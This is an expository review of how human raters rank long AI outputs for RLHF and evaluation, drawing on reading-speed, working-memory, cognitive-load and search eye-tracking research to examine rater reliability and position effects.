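# Human limits in comparing several long AI outputs side by side

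## How people are asked to rank AI outputs

Developers of AI systems often show people several answers to the same request and ask them to pick the best or rank them. Each complete answer, whether a text, a report or a piece of code, is an output. The person who compares them is a rater, though many papers use labeler, annotator or judge. Developers use raters' verdicts to train models and to measure how good a finished model is. Both uses assume that the rater read and understood the outputs, which is a much larger assumption for four or more reports of several thousand words each than for outputs a paragraph long. Few experiments test comparisons of that many long reports, so much of the evidence comes from web search, machine translation, economics and exam marking.

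### What happens to a verdict

The usual way to train a model on human verdicts is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The model produces two or more outputs for one request, and raters say which they prefer. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict those preferences. It takes in a request and an output and returns a single score. Training raises the scores of outputs that raters preferred and lowers the scores of those they rejected, so the gap between two scores indicates how likely a rater is to pick one output over the other. The reward model then scores new outputs from the original model in place of the raters, and the training procedure adjusts the original model towards outputs that score well.

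Raters judge only a small sample of outputs, and a reward model uses their judgments to score the rest. If raters share a bad habit, the model can carry it over to those scores. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns against treating preference data like the labels in a mathematical dataset, because people make these judgments under instructions and time pressure, and reasonable raters may disagree.

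Scoring a finished model can be simpler. On Arena (formerly LMArena), the best-known public leaderboard, a user sees answers from two anonymous models side by side and votes for the better one. Arena converts the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model for paired comparisons that works much like Elo ratings in chess. Most reward models are also based on Bradley–Terry.

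### Four ways of asking

A rater can score one output at a time, say from 1 to 7, or choose the better of two, which is called pairwise comparison. When shown more than two outputs, the rater can pick the best one, as in the four-way choices in OpenAI's *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), or rank them all, which is called listwise ranking. Researchers write K for the number of outputs a rater sees for one request.

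These formats yield different amounts of information. When a rater picks the best of four outputs, that choice settles three pairs, since the winner beats each of the others, but leaves the losers unordered. A full ranking of four settles all six pairs. In general, a ranking of K outputs settles K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so ranking appears to be a cheap way to collect comparisons when raters are paid by the hour.

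### The InstructGPT rankings

InstructGPT, the family of OpenAI models that came before ChatGPT, was trained using listwise ranking. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI and had them rank between 4 and 9 outputs per request "to speed up comparison collection". They used rankings for some 33,000 requests to train the reward model.

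The appendix to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* shows the screens labelers used. A labeler first rated each output from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it followed the instruction or contained violent content. The next screen showed all the outputs together, and the labeler ranked them from best to worst. OpenAI encouraged ties between outputs of similar quality, then dropped the tied pairs before training. The order of the steps matters because it means a labeler has at least opened every output before ranking them.

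Ouyang and colleagues trained the reward model on every pair in each ranking, which gave 6 pairs from a ranking of four outputs and 36 from a ranking of nine. Ranking nine outputs requires less reading than judging the 36 pairs one at a time, which would show the rater 72 outputs, with each of the nine appearing eight times. But the pairs from a ranking are not independent. A labeler who misreads the best of nine outputs and ranks it last gets eight pairs wrong, and all eight go into the training data.

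The outputs were short. OpenAI capped them at 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words), or roughly 750 English words. Sample answers that labelers wrote for customers' requests averaged 88 tokens, and half were 39 tokens or shorter. If the models' outputs averaged about the same length, nine of them totaled about 600 words.

Ouyang and colleagues report that two of the labelers who produced the training data gave the same verdict on the same comparison 72.6% of the time (plus or minus 1.5 points). The rate was 77.3% (plus or minus 1.3) among held-out labelers, a separate group whose verdicts never went into training. Ouyang and colleagues call these rates quite high and compare them with the 73% agreement among researchers in earlier work on summaries. Screening cannot explain the held-out group's higher rate, because that group did not take the screening test, part of which measured agreement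 with researchers on rankings.

Both figures are overall rates with no breakdown by K, so they don't show whether two labelers agreed less often when ranking nine outputs than when ranking four.

### What an agreement rate leaves out

An agreement rate is hard to read by itself because some agreement comes from luck. Suppose two raters judge the same 100 pairs and give the same verdict on 80. The agreement rate is 80%. If each rater chose the left-hand output in half of the pairs, two people tossing coins would have agreed on about 50. Kappa, a measure that Jacob Cohen published in 1960, gives the share of the remaining room that the raters filled:

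kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. A shared lean towards one side of the screen can inflate the agreement rate. If both raters choose the left-hand output 80 times in 100, they would agree on 68 pairs by chance alone (0.8 × 0.8 plus 0.2 × 0.2), and the same 80% agreement rate gives a kappa of only about 0.38.

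Published results show the same pattern. *CompareDR* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested automatic judges on 80 pairs of research reports against the choices of one human reviewer, who could pick either report or call a tie. The best method matched the reviewer on 86.25% of pairs, with a kappa of 0.746. Another matched on 63.75%, with a kappa about half as large, at 0.368. These figures compare each method with a single reviewer, so they don't measure how often a second reviewer would have agreed with the first.

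Two people who rank four outputs at random have a 1 in 24 chance of producing identical lists, and with nine outputs the chance falls to 1 in 362,880. Exact matches would be rare even among careful raters, so researchers commonly measure agreement by splitting each ranking into pairs of outputs and counting the pairs that raters order the same way.

### Formats in use in 2025 and 2026

People are still usually asked to compare outputs in pairs. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* attributes this to the simplicity of pairs and their fit with the statistics of choice. Arena gives similar reasons, saying that its rating method has a long record, is quick to compute and extends easily to correct for style. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) repeats the other common argument, that pairwise preferences are often easier to collect and more reliable than absolute scores. *JudgmentBench*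 (2026) provides some direct support for this argument. It constructed work at known levels of quality and found that comparative judgments recovered the known order better than marks against a rubric, a written list of criteria.

That argument supports comparing outputs rather than giving each one a mark, but it gives little reason to compare two outputs rather than five. The reasons Arena and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* give for using pairs are mostly about convenience and mathematics. Arguing for pairs because people cannot cope with more outputs would require separate evidence.

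Comparing in pairs also takes much more work as systems are added, since the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of systems. Wu and colleagues had nine systems answer 40 tasks, which makes 1,440 possible pairs of reports. The human reviewer judged 80 of them, and an AI judge handled the full set. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026) compared four systems by showing evaluators a random pair of answers at a time. Evaluators rated each pair on five qualities, using a five-point preference scale. The researchers discarded ratings that took under 10 seconds to ensure that evaluators had time to review both answers, but 10 seconds is very little time to review two answers to a medical question.

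Listwise ranking is still used where the outputs are longest. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's test of professional work, asked experts to rank two or more unlabeled pieces of work, then scored the results as pairs. The tasks take a professional seven hours on average, and grading one comparison took over an hour. The experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. That is close to the InstructGPT figure, but these experts were judging work from their own occupation and had far more time for each verdict, so the similarity doesn't show that length makes no difference.

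Academic groups use listwise ranking too. In *QUEST* (Xie et al., 2026), four annotators ranked four anonymous research reports, shown in random order, on each of 100 tasks, weighing readability, insight, completeness and obedience to instructions together. The paper gives each system's average rank (from 1.83 for the best to 3.79 for the worst) but no agreement rate, so the reliability of those ranks is hard to judge. For *Deep Academic Survey* (2026), experts read complete survey manuscripts and ranked up to three per topic. The researchers converted the rankings into 72 pairs, and at least two experts agreed on every pair.

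Some studies still ask people to mark each output separately. In *DRBench Pro* (2026), three annotators gave each of six reports per case a mark from 1 to 10 for breadth, depth and overall quality. Because the marks are used to rank the reports, each annotator still has to apply a consistent standard to all six.

Some evaluators have begun to rely less on people to compare outputs. *WorkFactory* (2026) gives the instructions for an AI judge that compares two anonymous submissions on a variant of the GDPval test. According to Sacra, a company-research site, Arena's mode for multi-step tasks uses more than simple pairwise votes, drawing on signals from the task record that include confirmed successes and the user's corrections.

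### How long outputs have become

The clearest measurements of length are for research reports. In *DRBench Pro*, reports on the same 144 cases averaged 5,273 words for Claude Opus 5, 4,447 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 8,987 for Perplexity Sonar Deep Research. Some systems wrote much less, such as Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which averaged 1,523. Going by these averages, the six reports that each annotator marked for one case totaled about 21,600 words, compared with perhaps 600 for nine InstructGPT answers.

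The jump is partly due to genre, since InstructGPT wasn't asked to write research reports. The figures also don't show a steady rise from year to year. *ResearchRubrics* (2025) recorded averages of about 7,500 words for Gemini's research agent, 6,300 for ChatGPT's and 1,800 for Perplexity's. Perplexity's reports were the shortest in that test but the longest in the other, though the tasks and product versions differed between the two. Still, a rater in 2026 can meet single outputs several times as long as InstructGPT's cap allowed, and outputs for the same request may differ in length by a factor of five.

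For code, the available figures measure total volume, not the length of individual changes. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, studied open-source AI projects from 224 organisations. Between early 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, the amount of code that regular contributors submitted rose by a median of 183%. Human reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of the early-2024 rate for changes with traces of AI use, and to 46% for other changes. People still formally reviewed about 80% of the changes without such traces, the same share as before. Bodkin and colleagues cautiously interpret the decline in comments as a sign of reduced attention, though it might also mean the code was cleaner.

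### Scalable oversight

Scalable oversight refers to methods meant to keep human supervision effective when AI work is too long or too hard for people to check unaided. Bodkin and colleagues trace two versions of the idea. In 2016, Dario Amodei and co-authors asked how to train AI systems well with only a limited amount of human oversight. By 2022, Samuel Bowman and co-authors were asking how to supervise systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires.

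Research on the second version tends to focus on hypothetical outputs that no expert could follow. Bodkin and colleagues argue that the volume of output threatens to overwhelm human oversight long before that point, and the figures on length and code lend their argument some support. A rater may understand each of six reports and still be unable to hold enough of all six in mind to rank them. This limit applies to any method that ends in a human verdict, even if AI assistants do most of the checking, because someone still has to take in what the assistants found. If the rater has not done so, the verdict looks the same in the data and is still used to train the reward model.

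## Reading time and memory: what a ranking of long texts demands

To rank long outputs, a rater first reads the request, and sometimes source documents, to work out what a good answer needs. The rater then reads each output while keeping in mind their view of the earlier ones, which means three views by the fourth output. Finally, they compare the outputs, recheck details they no longer remember clearly, and put the outputs in order. The time needed for a single reading is fairly predictable, but the amount of rereading depends on the rater's memory.

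### Reading time for four and nine outputs

Marc Brysbaert of Ghent University pooled 190 studies with 17,887 participants and found that people read an average of 238 words a minute, slower than the commonly quoted 300 (Warren, 2019, *Most comprehensive review to date*). Speeds ranged from just over 100 to nearly 400 in studies with very short passages, but stayed closer to the average with longer texts. Brysbaert left out studies in which participants had to memorize the text, so a rater who will need to recall an output three outputs later may well read more slowly than 238 words a minute.

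A rater who reads 240 words a minute needs 6.25 minutes to read a 1,500-word output and 25 minutes to read four of them once. If the rater forgot both outputs after each comparison, judging all six pairs would take 12 readings, or 75 minutes.

Sorting reduces the number of comparisons. To rank outputs A, B, C and D, the rater compares A with B and C with D, then compares the two winners. Suppose A and C win, and A then beats C. A is the best of the four, C is better than D, and only B's place is unknown. The rater then compares B with C, and with D if B loses to C. The full ranking takes at most five comparisons, or 10 readings and about 62 minutes. No method can guarantee fewer than five, because four outputs have 24 possible orders and four comparisons can produce only 16 different sets of results. For nine outputs, a sorting method that L. R. Ford Jr. and Selmer Johnson published in 1959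 needs at most 19 comparisons, while comparing every pair takes 36.

| Method | Four outputs | Nine outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Read each output once | 4 readings, 25 minutes | 9 readings, 56 minutes |
| Sort by pairs, reading both outputs afresh each time | At most 5 comparisons, about 62 minutes | At most 19 comparisons, about 4 hours |
| Compare every pair, reading both outputs afresh | 6 comparisons, 75 minutes | 36 comparisons, 7.5 hours |

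Sorting assumes that a rater who prefers A to C and C to D also prefers A to D. The rater never compares A with D directly, so an inconsistency would go unnoticed.

Showing all four outputs together takes 25 minutes, against 62 or 75 for the alternatives, if the rater reads each output once and remembers enough to order them. Rereading them all once brings the total to 50 minutes, and rereading them all twice brings it to 75, the same as judging six separate pairs. With nine outputs the possible saving is larger, but the rater has more to remember and starts the ninth output 50 minutes after starting the first.

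Research reports can take far longer. At the same speed, a single reading of the six *DRBench Pro* reports on one case takes about 90 minutes.

### How long raters actually take

Recorded times give some idea of how much raters read, though few studies record them for long outputs. In *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), 21 evaluators judged chatbot replies, each completing 100 items from a helpfulness dataset and 100 from a harmlessness dataset. A verdict took just under a minute on average. That figure excludes idle pauses longer than 30 seconds, so it may leave out some silent reading. Explaining the verdict aloud afterwards took about five times as long as reaching it.

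In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven undergraduates read 60 pairs of stories of about 450 words each and made six choices about every pair. The median time per pair was 5.2 minutes. Reading 900 words at 240 a minute takes 3.75 minutes, which leaves about a minute and a half for the six choices. Individual medians ranged from 108 to 418 seconds. To finish in 108 seconds, the fastest reader must have read at least 500 words a minute or skipped some of the text. The researchers kept this reader's data because the reader was an English major with professional reading experience and worked at a steady pace.

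CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, timed annotators who chose between two long answers based on a source document. Choosing alone took 419 seconds on average, or about seven minutes. When annotators also marked the passages they liked and disliked and gave reasons, the average rose to only 455 seconds. CH-Wang and colleagues suggest that the extra work added little time because annotators already had to read a difficult question and both answers carefully, and weigh up their preferences, before choosing.

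The lawyers in *JudgmentBench* were much quicker. Each compared every pair among three answers to a legal task. The median comparison took 1.92 minutes, although the instructions allowed up to 20. In a quarter of the comparisons, one answer was at least 962 words longer than the other, so the extra words alone would have taken four minutes to read.

Memory could account for some of that speed. The three pairs used the same three answers, so the second pair contained only one new answer and the third contained none. A lawyer who remembered the answers could judge the last pair without reading anything, and ranking several outputs together is supposed to reduce reading in the same way. The researchers also raise the possibility that lawyers took shortcuts, such as favoring the longer answer, and a median time can't show whether lawyers remembered the answers well or skimmed them.

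### What working memory can hold

Working memory is the small amount of information a person can keep in mind and use at once. Miller's *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (1956) gave the best-known estimate of such a limit, about seven items. Miller suspected, however, that the number seven appeared in so many experiments by coincidence.

The paper is more useful on what counts as an item. The limit seemed to apply to the number of units, which Miller called chunks, almost regardless of how much information each one contained. If memory held a fixed amount of information, a person who can repeat seven digits should manage only two or three random words, because each word carries about three times as much information as a digit. But Miller describes an experiment in which people could repeat about nine binary digits (ones and zeros) and still managed about five one-syllable words.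 A beginner at Morse code hears every dot and dash as a separate chunk, but with practice the chunks become letters, then words, then phrases. The psychologist Sidney Smith practiced translating groups of binary digits into larger numbers and could then repeat about 40 binary digits in a row.

*The magical number 4 in short-term memory* (2001), a review by the psychologist Nelson Cowan, lowered the estimate to three to five chunks, with an average of about four. Cowan defines a chunk as a set of concepts with strong links to one another and much weaker links to the other chunks in use. Someone who recognizes FBI, CBS, IBM and IRS in the letters "fbicbsibmirs" has four chunks to remember instead of 12 separate letters.

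The research doesn't show that a person can rank four outputs but not five, partly because an output isn't a chunk. A rater may remember a report as "the thorough one", which is probably one chunk, or as a sound method, a weak second section and a missed budget limit, which could be three. Remembering three points about each of four reports means remembering 12 points, well above either estimate. An expert who recognizes a familiar type of mistake may store several of those points as one. Miller admitted that the definition of a chunk was not very precise even for lists of words, and it is far less precise for opinions about reports.

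Ranking also falls outside the conditions under which Cowan's limit applies. Cowan excludes tasks in which the material stays in view, because people can refresh their memory by looking again. Raters can usually do this, so they may cope with more than four outputs. Cowan also excludes tasks in which people must store some information while processing more, because the processing takes up some of the same capacity. In one such task, people compare each item in a series with the one that came several places earlier, which they find hard even when the gap is only three items. A rater reading a fourth report while remembering the first three is in a similar position, which could bring the number below four. Because these two differences have opposite effects, the studies don't establish a maximum K.

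Psychologists also disagree about whether a general limit exists. Cowan lists seven opposing views. One is that memories fade with time, however many there are. Another, which Cowan says may be the default view, is that every task has its own limit. If so, the only way to find the limit for ranking reports is to test people on that task. Neither estimate measures long-term memory, which a rater uses to remember the gist of the first report 20 minutes later.

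Miller's paper also supports comparison. People can reliably sort a single quality, such as the pitch of a tone, into only about seven grades when they judge each example by itself. One way around this limit is to judge examples against each other, as raters do when they compare outputs. But raters must then keep both outputs in mind or in view, which relies more heavily on memory. Miller also noted that people who judge several qualities at once become less accurate on each. The evidence comes from simple sights and sounds, but it gives some reason for caution when raters have to weigh readability, insight and completeness in a single verdict.

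### Cognitive load and the cost of matching passages

Cognitive load is the demand a task makes on working memory and attention. The educational psychologist John Sweller set out cognitive load theory in 1988 to explain why students who solve problems often learn little from them. He argued that searching for a solution uses up the working memory they need to learn the method. The theory distinguishes between intrinsic load, which comes from the material itself, and extraneous load, which comes from its presentation. A later version added germane load, the effort that goes into learning.

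A geometry diagram with its explanation underneath is a standard example of extraneous load. Neither part makes sense alone, so the student reads a step, holds it in mind and searches the diagram for the angle it refers to. Sweller and Paul Chandler studied this as the split-attention effect. Students generally learn more when each step appears next to the part of the diagram it describes.

Raters face a similar problem when outputs are in separate columns or browser tabs. One report may discuss costs in its opening paragraph, another in a table and a third across two later sections. To compare them on cost, the rater has to find the relevant passages and remember each one while looking for the next. Longer outputs make the search longer, even if every sentence is easy to understand. Applying split-attention research to raters is an analogy, because the experiments usually measure how much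 students learn from a lesson, while a rater needs to reach a sound verdict.

In a 2010 review of cognitive load theory, the education researcher Ton de Jong questioned whether researchers can tell its three types of load apart or measure them separately. Without separate measures, a researcher can explain almost any result after the fact by calling the extra load extraneous if students did worse and germane if they did better. Sweller later stopped treating germane load as an independent source of load. The criticism matters less for the finding that people lose time and accuracy when they have to search for matching information, because that finding doesn't depend on dividing load into types.

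### An experiment with one answer and ten

Researchers often measure workload with questionnaires. The most common is the NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX, which Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland developed in 1988. According to *Investigating the Task Load of Investigating the Task Load in Visualization Studies* (2025), it divides workload into mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and performance. Participants rate each one after finishing a task. *Connecting the Dots* (2026) gives the performance question as "How successful were you in accomplishing what you were asked to do?" In the full procedure, participants also indicate how much each component matters to them, but researchers often skip this step and use the unweighted ratings.

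In *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust*, Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025) used NASA-TLX to measure the perceived workload of people who saw either one AI answer or ten. They mainly wanted to know whether seeing several answers to the same question would change how much people trusted the model and how human it seemed. They expected ten answers to be more work, so they also tested a display that highlighted similar passages across the answers in matching colors.

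The 19 participants were nearly all graduate students. Each received one of four questions and answered it unaided before seeing any AI answers. The questions were "Who invented the lightbulb?", a logic puzzle about three people's siblings, whether Jupiter is denser than Saturn, and a request for advice on work-life balance. Every participant then saw one GPT-4 answer, ten answers in plain text and ten with highlighting, in varying order. They had up to two minutes for the single answer and up to four minutes for the ten plain ones. After each condition, they filled in the NASA-TLX and questionnaires about trust and human likeness.

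Swoopes and colleagues found no significant difference between the conditions on any questionnaire, including reported workload. They still write that the load of reading ten answers cannot be the same as that of reading one if someone "truly engages" with them, and suspect that participants may not have engaged thoroughly enough for their scores to rise. They also consider that the difference may have been too small to detect, that 19 participants may have been too few, and that the ten answers may have been too similar to require much thought. The highlighting may have added as much load as it removed.

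Some participants took agreement among the ten answers as a sign that the model was reliable. In the group with the logic puzzle, one participant was surprised at how often the answers disagreed, and another concluded that the model had no idea what it was talking about. The answers were so short that a quick look could be enough to form these impressions. The ten answers to the logic puzzle that the paper reproduces total about 475 words, which takes two minutes to read at 240 words a minute. Ranking four outputs of 1,500 words involves more than 12 times as much text, and participants did not have to rank the ten answers at all. A null result with ten short answers therefore provides very little evidence about the load of ranking long ones.

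### What a workload questionnaire can miss

NASA-TLX can detect differences in load. *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* (2026) used it to confirm that complex conversations with a chatbot were more demanding than simple ones. Participants who reported higher mental demand also recalled slightly more of the conversation, but the correlation was only 0.13, so reported demand accounted for less than 2% of the variation in recall. A workload score is therefore a poor guide to how much a particular person took in. The positive correlation does fit the explanation that Swoopes and colleagues suspect, since people who pay more attention may both remember more and find the task harder.

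A low score is ambiguous for the same reason. A rater who understood ten reports easily and a rater who skimmed them could both report low effort. The question about performance doesn't distinguish between them, because a rater who missed an error has no reason to feel unsuccessful.

A questionnaire at the end of a task also gives a single set of ratings for the whole task. Ranking might be easy for the first two outputs and hard once the rater starts to compare all four, but the ratings would not show this change. *Asking Questions the Right Way* (2026) measured load continuously, using the ratio of two types of brain wave recorded while people worked with two AI systems. The systems differed by 29% on this measure while participants waited for output and by 19% while they read it. The experiment had only four participants, so it illustrates the method but provides little evidence about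 load itself.

Tracking eye movements would test the suspicion about engagement more directly. Swoopes and colleagues plan to do this in their next study, to see whether people's gaze moves between matching passages in different answers.

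## Which outputs, and which parts of them, get read

Researchers began using eye trackers to study web search around 2003, so they know much more about how people read search results than about how raters read AI outputs. Searchers and raters both divide their attention among several candidates on one screen. A position effect is a change in how much people read a candidate, or in how they judge it, caused only by where it appears. The search experiments measured position effects with very short texts. Two experiments from 2025 recorded how people read pairs of AI responses.

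An eye tracker records fixations, which are pauses of about 200 to 300 milliseconds when the eye takes in information. Between fixations the eye jumps too quickly to take in anything new. Granka, Feusner and Lorigo warn in *Eyetracking in Online Search* that many trackers are accurate only to within one degree of visual angle, or 32 to 53 pixels on a typical monitor of the time, while a line of web text is about 10 pixels high. A tracker can therefore show which search result a person looked at, but usually not which line.

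### Where searchers look

Granka, Joachims and Gay (2004), in *Eye-Tracking Analysis of User Behavior in WWW Search*, tracked university students' eye movements as they used Google to answer ten questions. Each result, or snippet, consisted of a title, a short excerpt and a web address. The researchers obtained complete recordings from 26 students, covering 397 queries. Students took an average of 7.78 seconds to choose a link, and about 11 seconds on the hardest questions. They looked at the first two snippets for almost the same time and at the third for much less.

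Students' attention to a result depended on its rank and on whether they had to scroll to see it. Only the first five or six results were visible without scrolling, and just one student clicked on the seventh, which was often just below the bottom of the screen. Students who scrolled gave the sixth to tenth results roughly equal attention.

*Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback* (Joachims, Granka and colleagues, 2005) gives a fuller analysis, with usable recordings from 29 students. It appears to describe the same experiment, since the students' average age and the numbers of men and women match, so the two papers don't count as independent evidence. Students who clicked the top link usually did so before looking at most of the page. They had already looked at the second result 57% of the time, the fourth 17% and the sixth 4%.

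Students who clicked further down had looked at more of the results, but not all of them. Before clicking the third link, they had looked at the second result 83% of the time and the first 74% of the time. Some of these gaps are recording errors. The tracker missed some looks at the link the student clicked, including nearly one in five at the sixth position.

### Whether position also changes the choice

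Students clicked the top link far more often than the second, although they looked at both about equally. To test whether this may have been because Google put the better result first, Joachims and colleagues recruited 22 more students and obtained usable eye-tracking data from 16. Six saw Google's normal order, five saw the top two results swapped, and five saw the whole page reversed. A server changed the pages before they reached the students, and none of the students suspected anything. Separate judges, who mostly agreed with one another, ranked the snippets by relevance.

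The clearest test comes from searches in which a student clicked exactly one of the top two links. If position had no influence, students should click the more relevant link equally often whether it is listed first or second.

| Order of results | More relevant link on top | More relevant link second |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Students chose it 19 times out of 20 | Students chose it 2 times out of 7 |
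| Swapped | Students chose it 15 times out of 16 | Students chose it 7 times out of 17 |

The result of 2 out of 7 comes from very few searches, but the swapped order shows the same pattern. Across both orders, the more relevant link won 34 out of 36 times when it was on top and 9 out of 24 times when it was second. These searches came from a small group of students who each contributed several, so the true difference could be much larger or smaller.

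With the results in reverse order, students looked at more snippets and clicked less often, and the average position of the link they clicked moved from 2.66 to 4.03. *In Google we trust* (Pan, Hembrooke and colleagues, 2007) reports that despite this extra scrutiny, students succeeded less often than they did with the normal order. Both papers interpret the preference for high positions as trust in Google. The papers share several authors and the same three orders, and seem to draw on the same students.

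In an independent Dublin study, *Are People Biased in Their Use of Search Engines?*, Keane, O'Brien and Smyth (2008) had 30 science undergraduates answer computing questions with a simulated Google that sometimes reversed the order of its results. Google's top-ranked result received 70% of first clicks when it was at the top of the page and 10% when it was at the bottom. Its tenth-ranked result received 41% at the top and 2% at the bottom. Another 14 students, who ranked results presented in random order, largely agreed with Google about which were best, so the better results were fairly easy to recognize for anyone who looked.

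Keane and colleagues doubt that trust fully explains this, citing an earlier experiment by two of them that found the same bias in simple text lists. They suggest that people may accept the first result that seems good enough. The distinction matters for raters, who usually have no reason to trust the order of the outputs but may have good reason to save effort.

In April 2016, Schultheiß, Sünkler and Lewandowski repeated the experiment by Pan and colleagues with 25 students in Germany and got partly different results (*We still trust in Google, but less than 10 years ago*). Students with the reversed page spent 37.6 seconds on it, compared with 16.5 seconds for the normal page. Position predicted how often they looked at a snippet better than relevance did, but relevance was by far the stronger predictor of clicks. Position still had some effect on clicks, as the best result received about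 80% of first clicks at the top, 55% in second place and 50% at the bottom, where the Dublin students had given it only 10%.

Schultheiß and colleagues suggest that people may have become better searchers in the decade between the two studies, or that their students, most of whom studied library science or related subjects, were unusually skilled. The studies also measured relevance differently. Pan and colleagues used outside judges, while the German students rated the snippets themselves after finishing each task. Schultheiß and colleagues consider this an improvement because it captures what the searcher thought. But students may rate a result more highly because they have just clicked on it, which would make relevance look more influential than it was.

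These experiments provide stronger evidence that position affects attention than that it affects choice. Position influenced where people looked in both the original eye-tracking research and the German replication. The Dublin experiment recorded clicks but not eye movements. How often people chose a better result lower down varied a lot between experiments.

### Whether people read a list in order

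On average, the students in the experiment by Joachims and colleagues read from top to bottom. They reached the first two results within two or three fixations, took much longer to reach the third, and reached the results below the edge of the screen much later. But an average can show this order even if few individuals followed it exactly. *Eye tracking and online search* (Lorigo, Haridasan and colleagues, 2008) surveyed three experiments and found that each was hindered by a lack of tools for analyzing scanpaths, the full sequences of fixations that show each person's route through a page.

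Klöckner, Wirschum and Jameson (2004), in *Depth- and Breadth-First Processing of Search Result Lists*, classified individuals by how they worked through search results. They gave 41 people ten minutes to learn about a topic from a page of 25 results. About 65% worked strictly one result at a time, deciding whether to open each document before looking at the next snippet. Another 20% sometimes looked a few results ahead, and 15% went through the whole list before opening anything.

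In a second experiment, the researchers let 27 people open at most ten documents and paid them for each relevant one. This made looking ahead worthwhile, and the share who practically never did so was lower, at 52%, but only 11% read the whole list first. People ranking outputs have to do roughly what that 11% did, because they can't place the first output without knowing what the others are like. Participants who looked far ahead tended to like the idea of a checkbox beside each result for tracking promising ones, which is consistent with the memory problem raters face.

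Other research has found that gaze patterns vary between people and between pages. In *Individual Differences In Gaze Patterns For Web Search*, Dumais, Buscher and Cutrell included ads and related searches in their analysis and grouped searchers by how they looked at the whole page. Out of My Gord's *Just in Time for Christmas* (2019) quotes a finding that gaze is no longer linear on pages with many visual elements, because these elements draw attention to nearby results. It also argues that the searcher's purpose matters even more. AI reports often contain tables, headings and charts, so a rater's path through them may also depend on formatting and on what the rater wants to check.

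### Separating unread from rejected

Search companies learn from clicks, but a missing click is ambiguous because the person may have disliked the result or never looked at it. Researchers therefore assume that people click only on results they have examined, an assumption called the examination hypothesis. Click models express this assumption as probabilities.

In the position-based model, one of several that Grotov and colleagues (2015), in *A comparative study of click models for web search*, compared, a click requires two things. The person must examine the result, which depends on its position, and the result must be relevant:

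P(click) = P(person examines this position) × P(result is relevant)

Suppose people look at the top search position 90% of the time and the fifth position 30% of the time. A result with a 60% chance of being relevant would get clicks in 54% of searches at the top but only 18% in fifth place. An engineer who knows how often people look at each position can correct for this by dividing 54% by 0.9 and 18% by 0.3, which gives 60% in both cases.

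The cascade model describes the process differently. A person starts at the top, decides whether each result is worthwhile, clicks the first one that is, and leaves. Write r1, r2 and so on for the chance that the person finds each result worthwhile. Then:

P(person examines position i) = (1 − r1) × (1 − r2) × … × (1 − r(i−1))

P(person clicks position i) = ri × P(person examines position i)

Suppose three mediocre results stand above a good one.

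| Position | Chance that the person finds it worthwhile | Chance that the person examines it | Chance that the person clicks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 100% | 40% |
| 2 | 40% | 60% | 24% |
| 3 | 40% | 36% | 14% |
| 4 | 80% | 22% | 17% |

The last result is twice as good as the first but gets fewer than half as many clicks. If it moved to the top, it would be clicked 80% of the time, and the chance that a user examines whichever result is in fourth place would drop from 22% to 7%. In the position-based model, that chance would stay the same. The attention a result gets in the cascade model therefore depends on the quality of every result above it.

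Craswell, Taylor and colleagues (2008), in *An experimental comparison of click position-bias models*, tested four explanations of position bias by altering a major search engine's rankings and recording how clicks changed. The cascade model best explained the bias near the top of the page. Simpler explanations did worse, including that some people click the top result indiscriminately and that attention fades with rank.

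The cascade model would fit a rater who has to pick the best of four outputs and stops at the first good one. It fits a full ranking less well, because the rater has to place every output. A full ranking also makes unread outputs harder to detect. A search log shows no click on a result the searcher never reached, so an engineer can allow for the possibility that it went unseen, but a ranking includes every output whether or not the rater read it.

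If a rater ranks four outputs without reading one of them, that affects three of the six pairs used to train the reward model. Correcting for this the way engineers correct click data would require an estimate of how often raters read each output, which a ranking alone doesn't provide.

### Lists and grids

If position matters because a list looks like a ranking, a different layout might weaken the effect. Kammerer and Gerjets (2014) tested this in *The Role of Search Result Position and Source Trustworthiness*, with a task closer to rating than most search experiments. Students advised an imaginary friend about two treatments for an inflammatory disease of the spine. For each treatment, they had four minutes and nine search results, which led to sources ranging from official institutions to companies and internet forums. No single page was enough, so they needed to weigh several. They then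 listed arguments for and against the treatments.

Forty students saw the results in an ordinary list and another 40 saw them in a grid of three rows and three columns. In each group, half saw the most trustworthy sources first and half saw them last. Kammerer and Gerjets had set the order beforehand by asking 24 other students to rank the sources. The averages for each treatment's results, with the arguments counted across both treatments, were:

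| | List, best first | List, best last | Grid, best first | Grid, best last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Results viewed before opening a page | 2.85 | 5.33 | 4.48 | 5.45 |
| Pages opened from the three best sources | 2.53 | 1.53 | 2.35 | 2.28 |
| Seconds spent on those pages | 130 | 89 | 124 | 113 |
| Arguments drawn from those pages | 5.85 | 4.00 | 5.55 | 5.40 |

In the list, students took about a third fewer arguments from the best sources when those sources were moved to the bottom. When the poorest sources came first, students looked at more results before opening one, so they weren't following the order blindly. They then opened good, middling and poor sources about equally often. In the grid, the order made no significant difference to any of these measures.

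Most grid users also looked around in no clear order. Kammerer and Gerjets compared each student's path with row-by-row and column-by-column routes. They classed five of the 40 students as keeping closely to the rows and nine as leaning towards the columns. The other 26 followed neither route closely.

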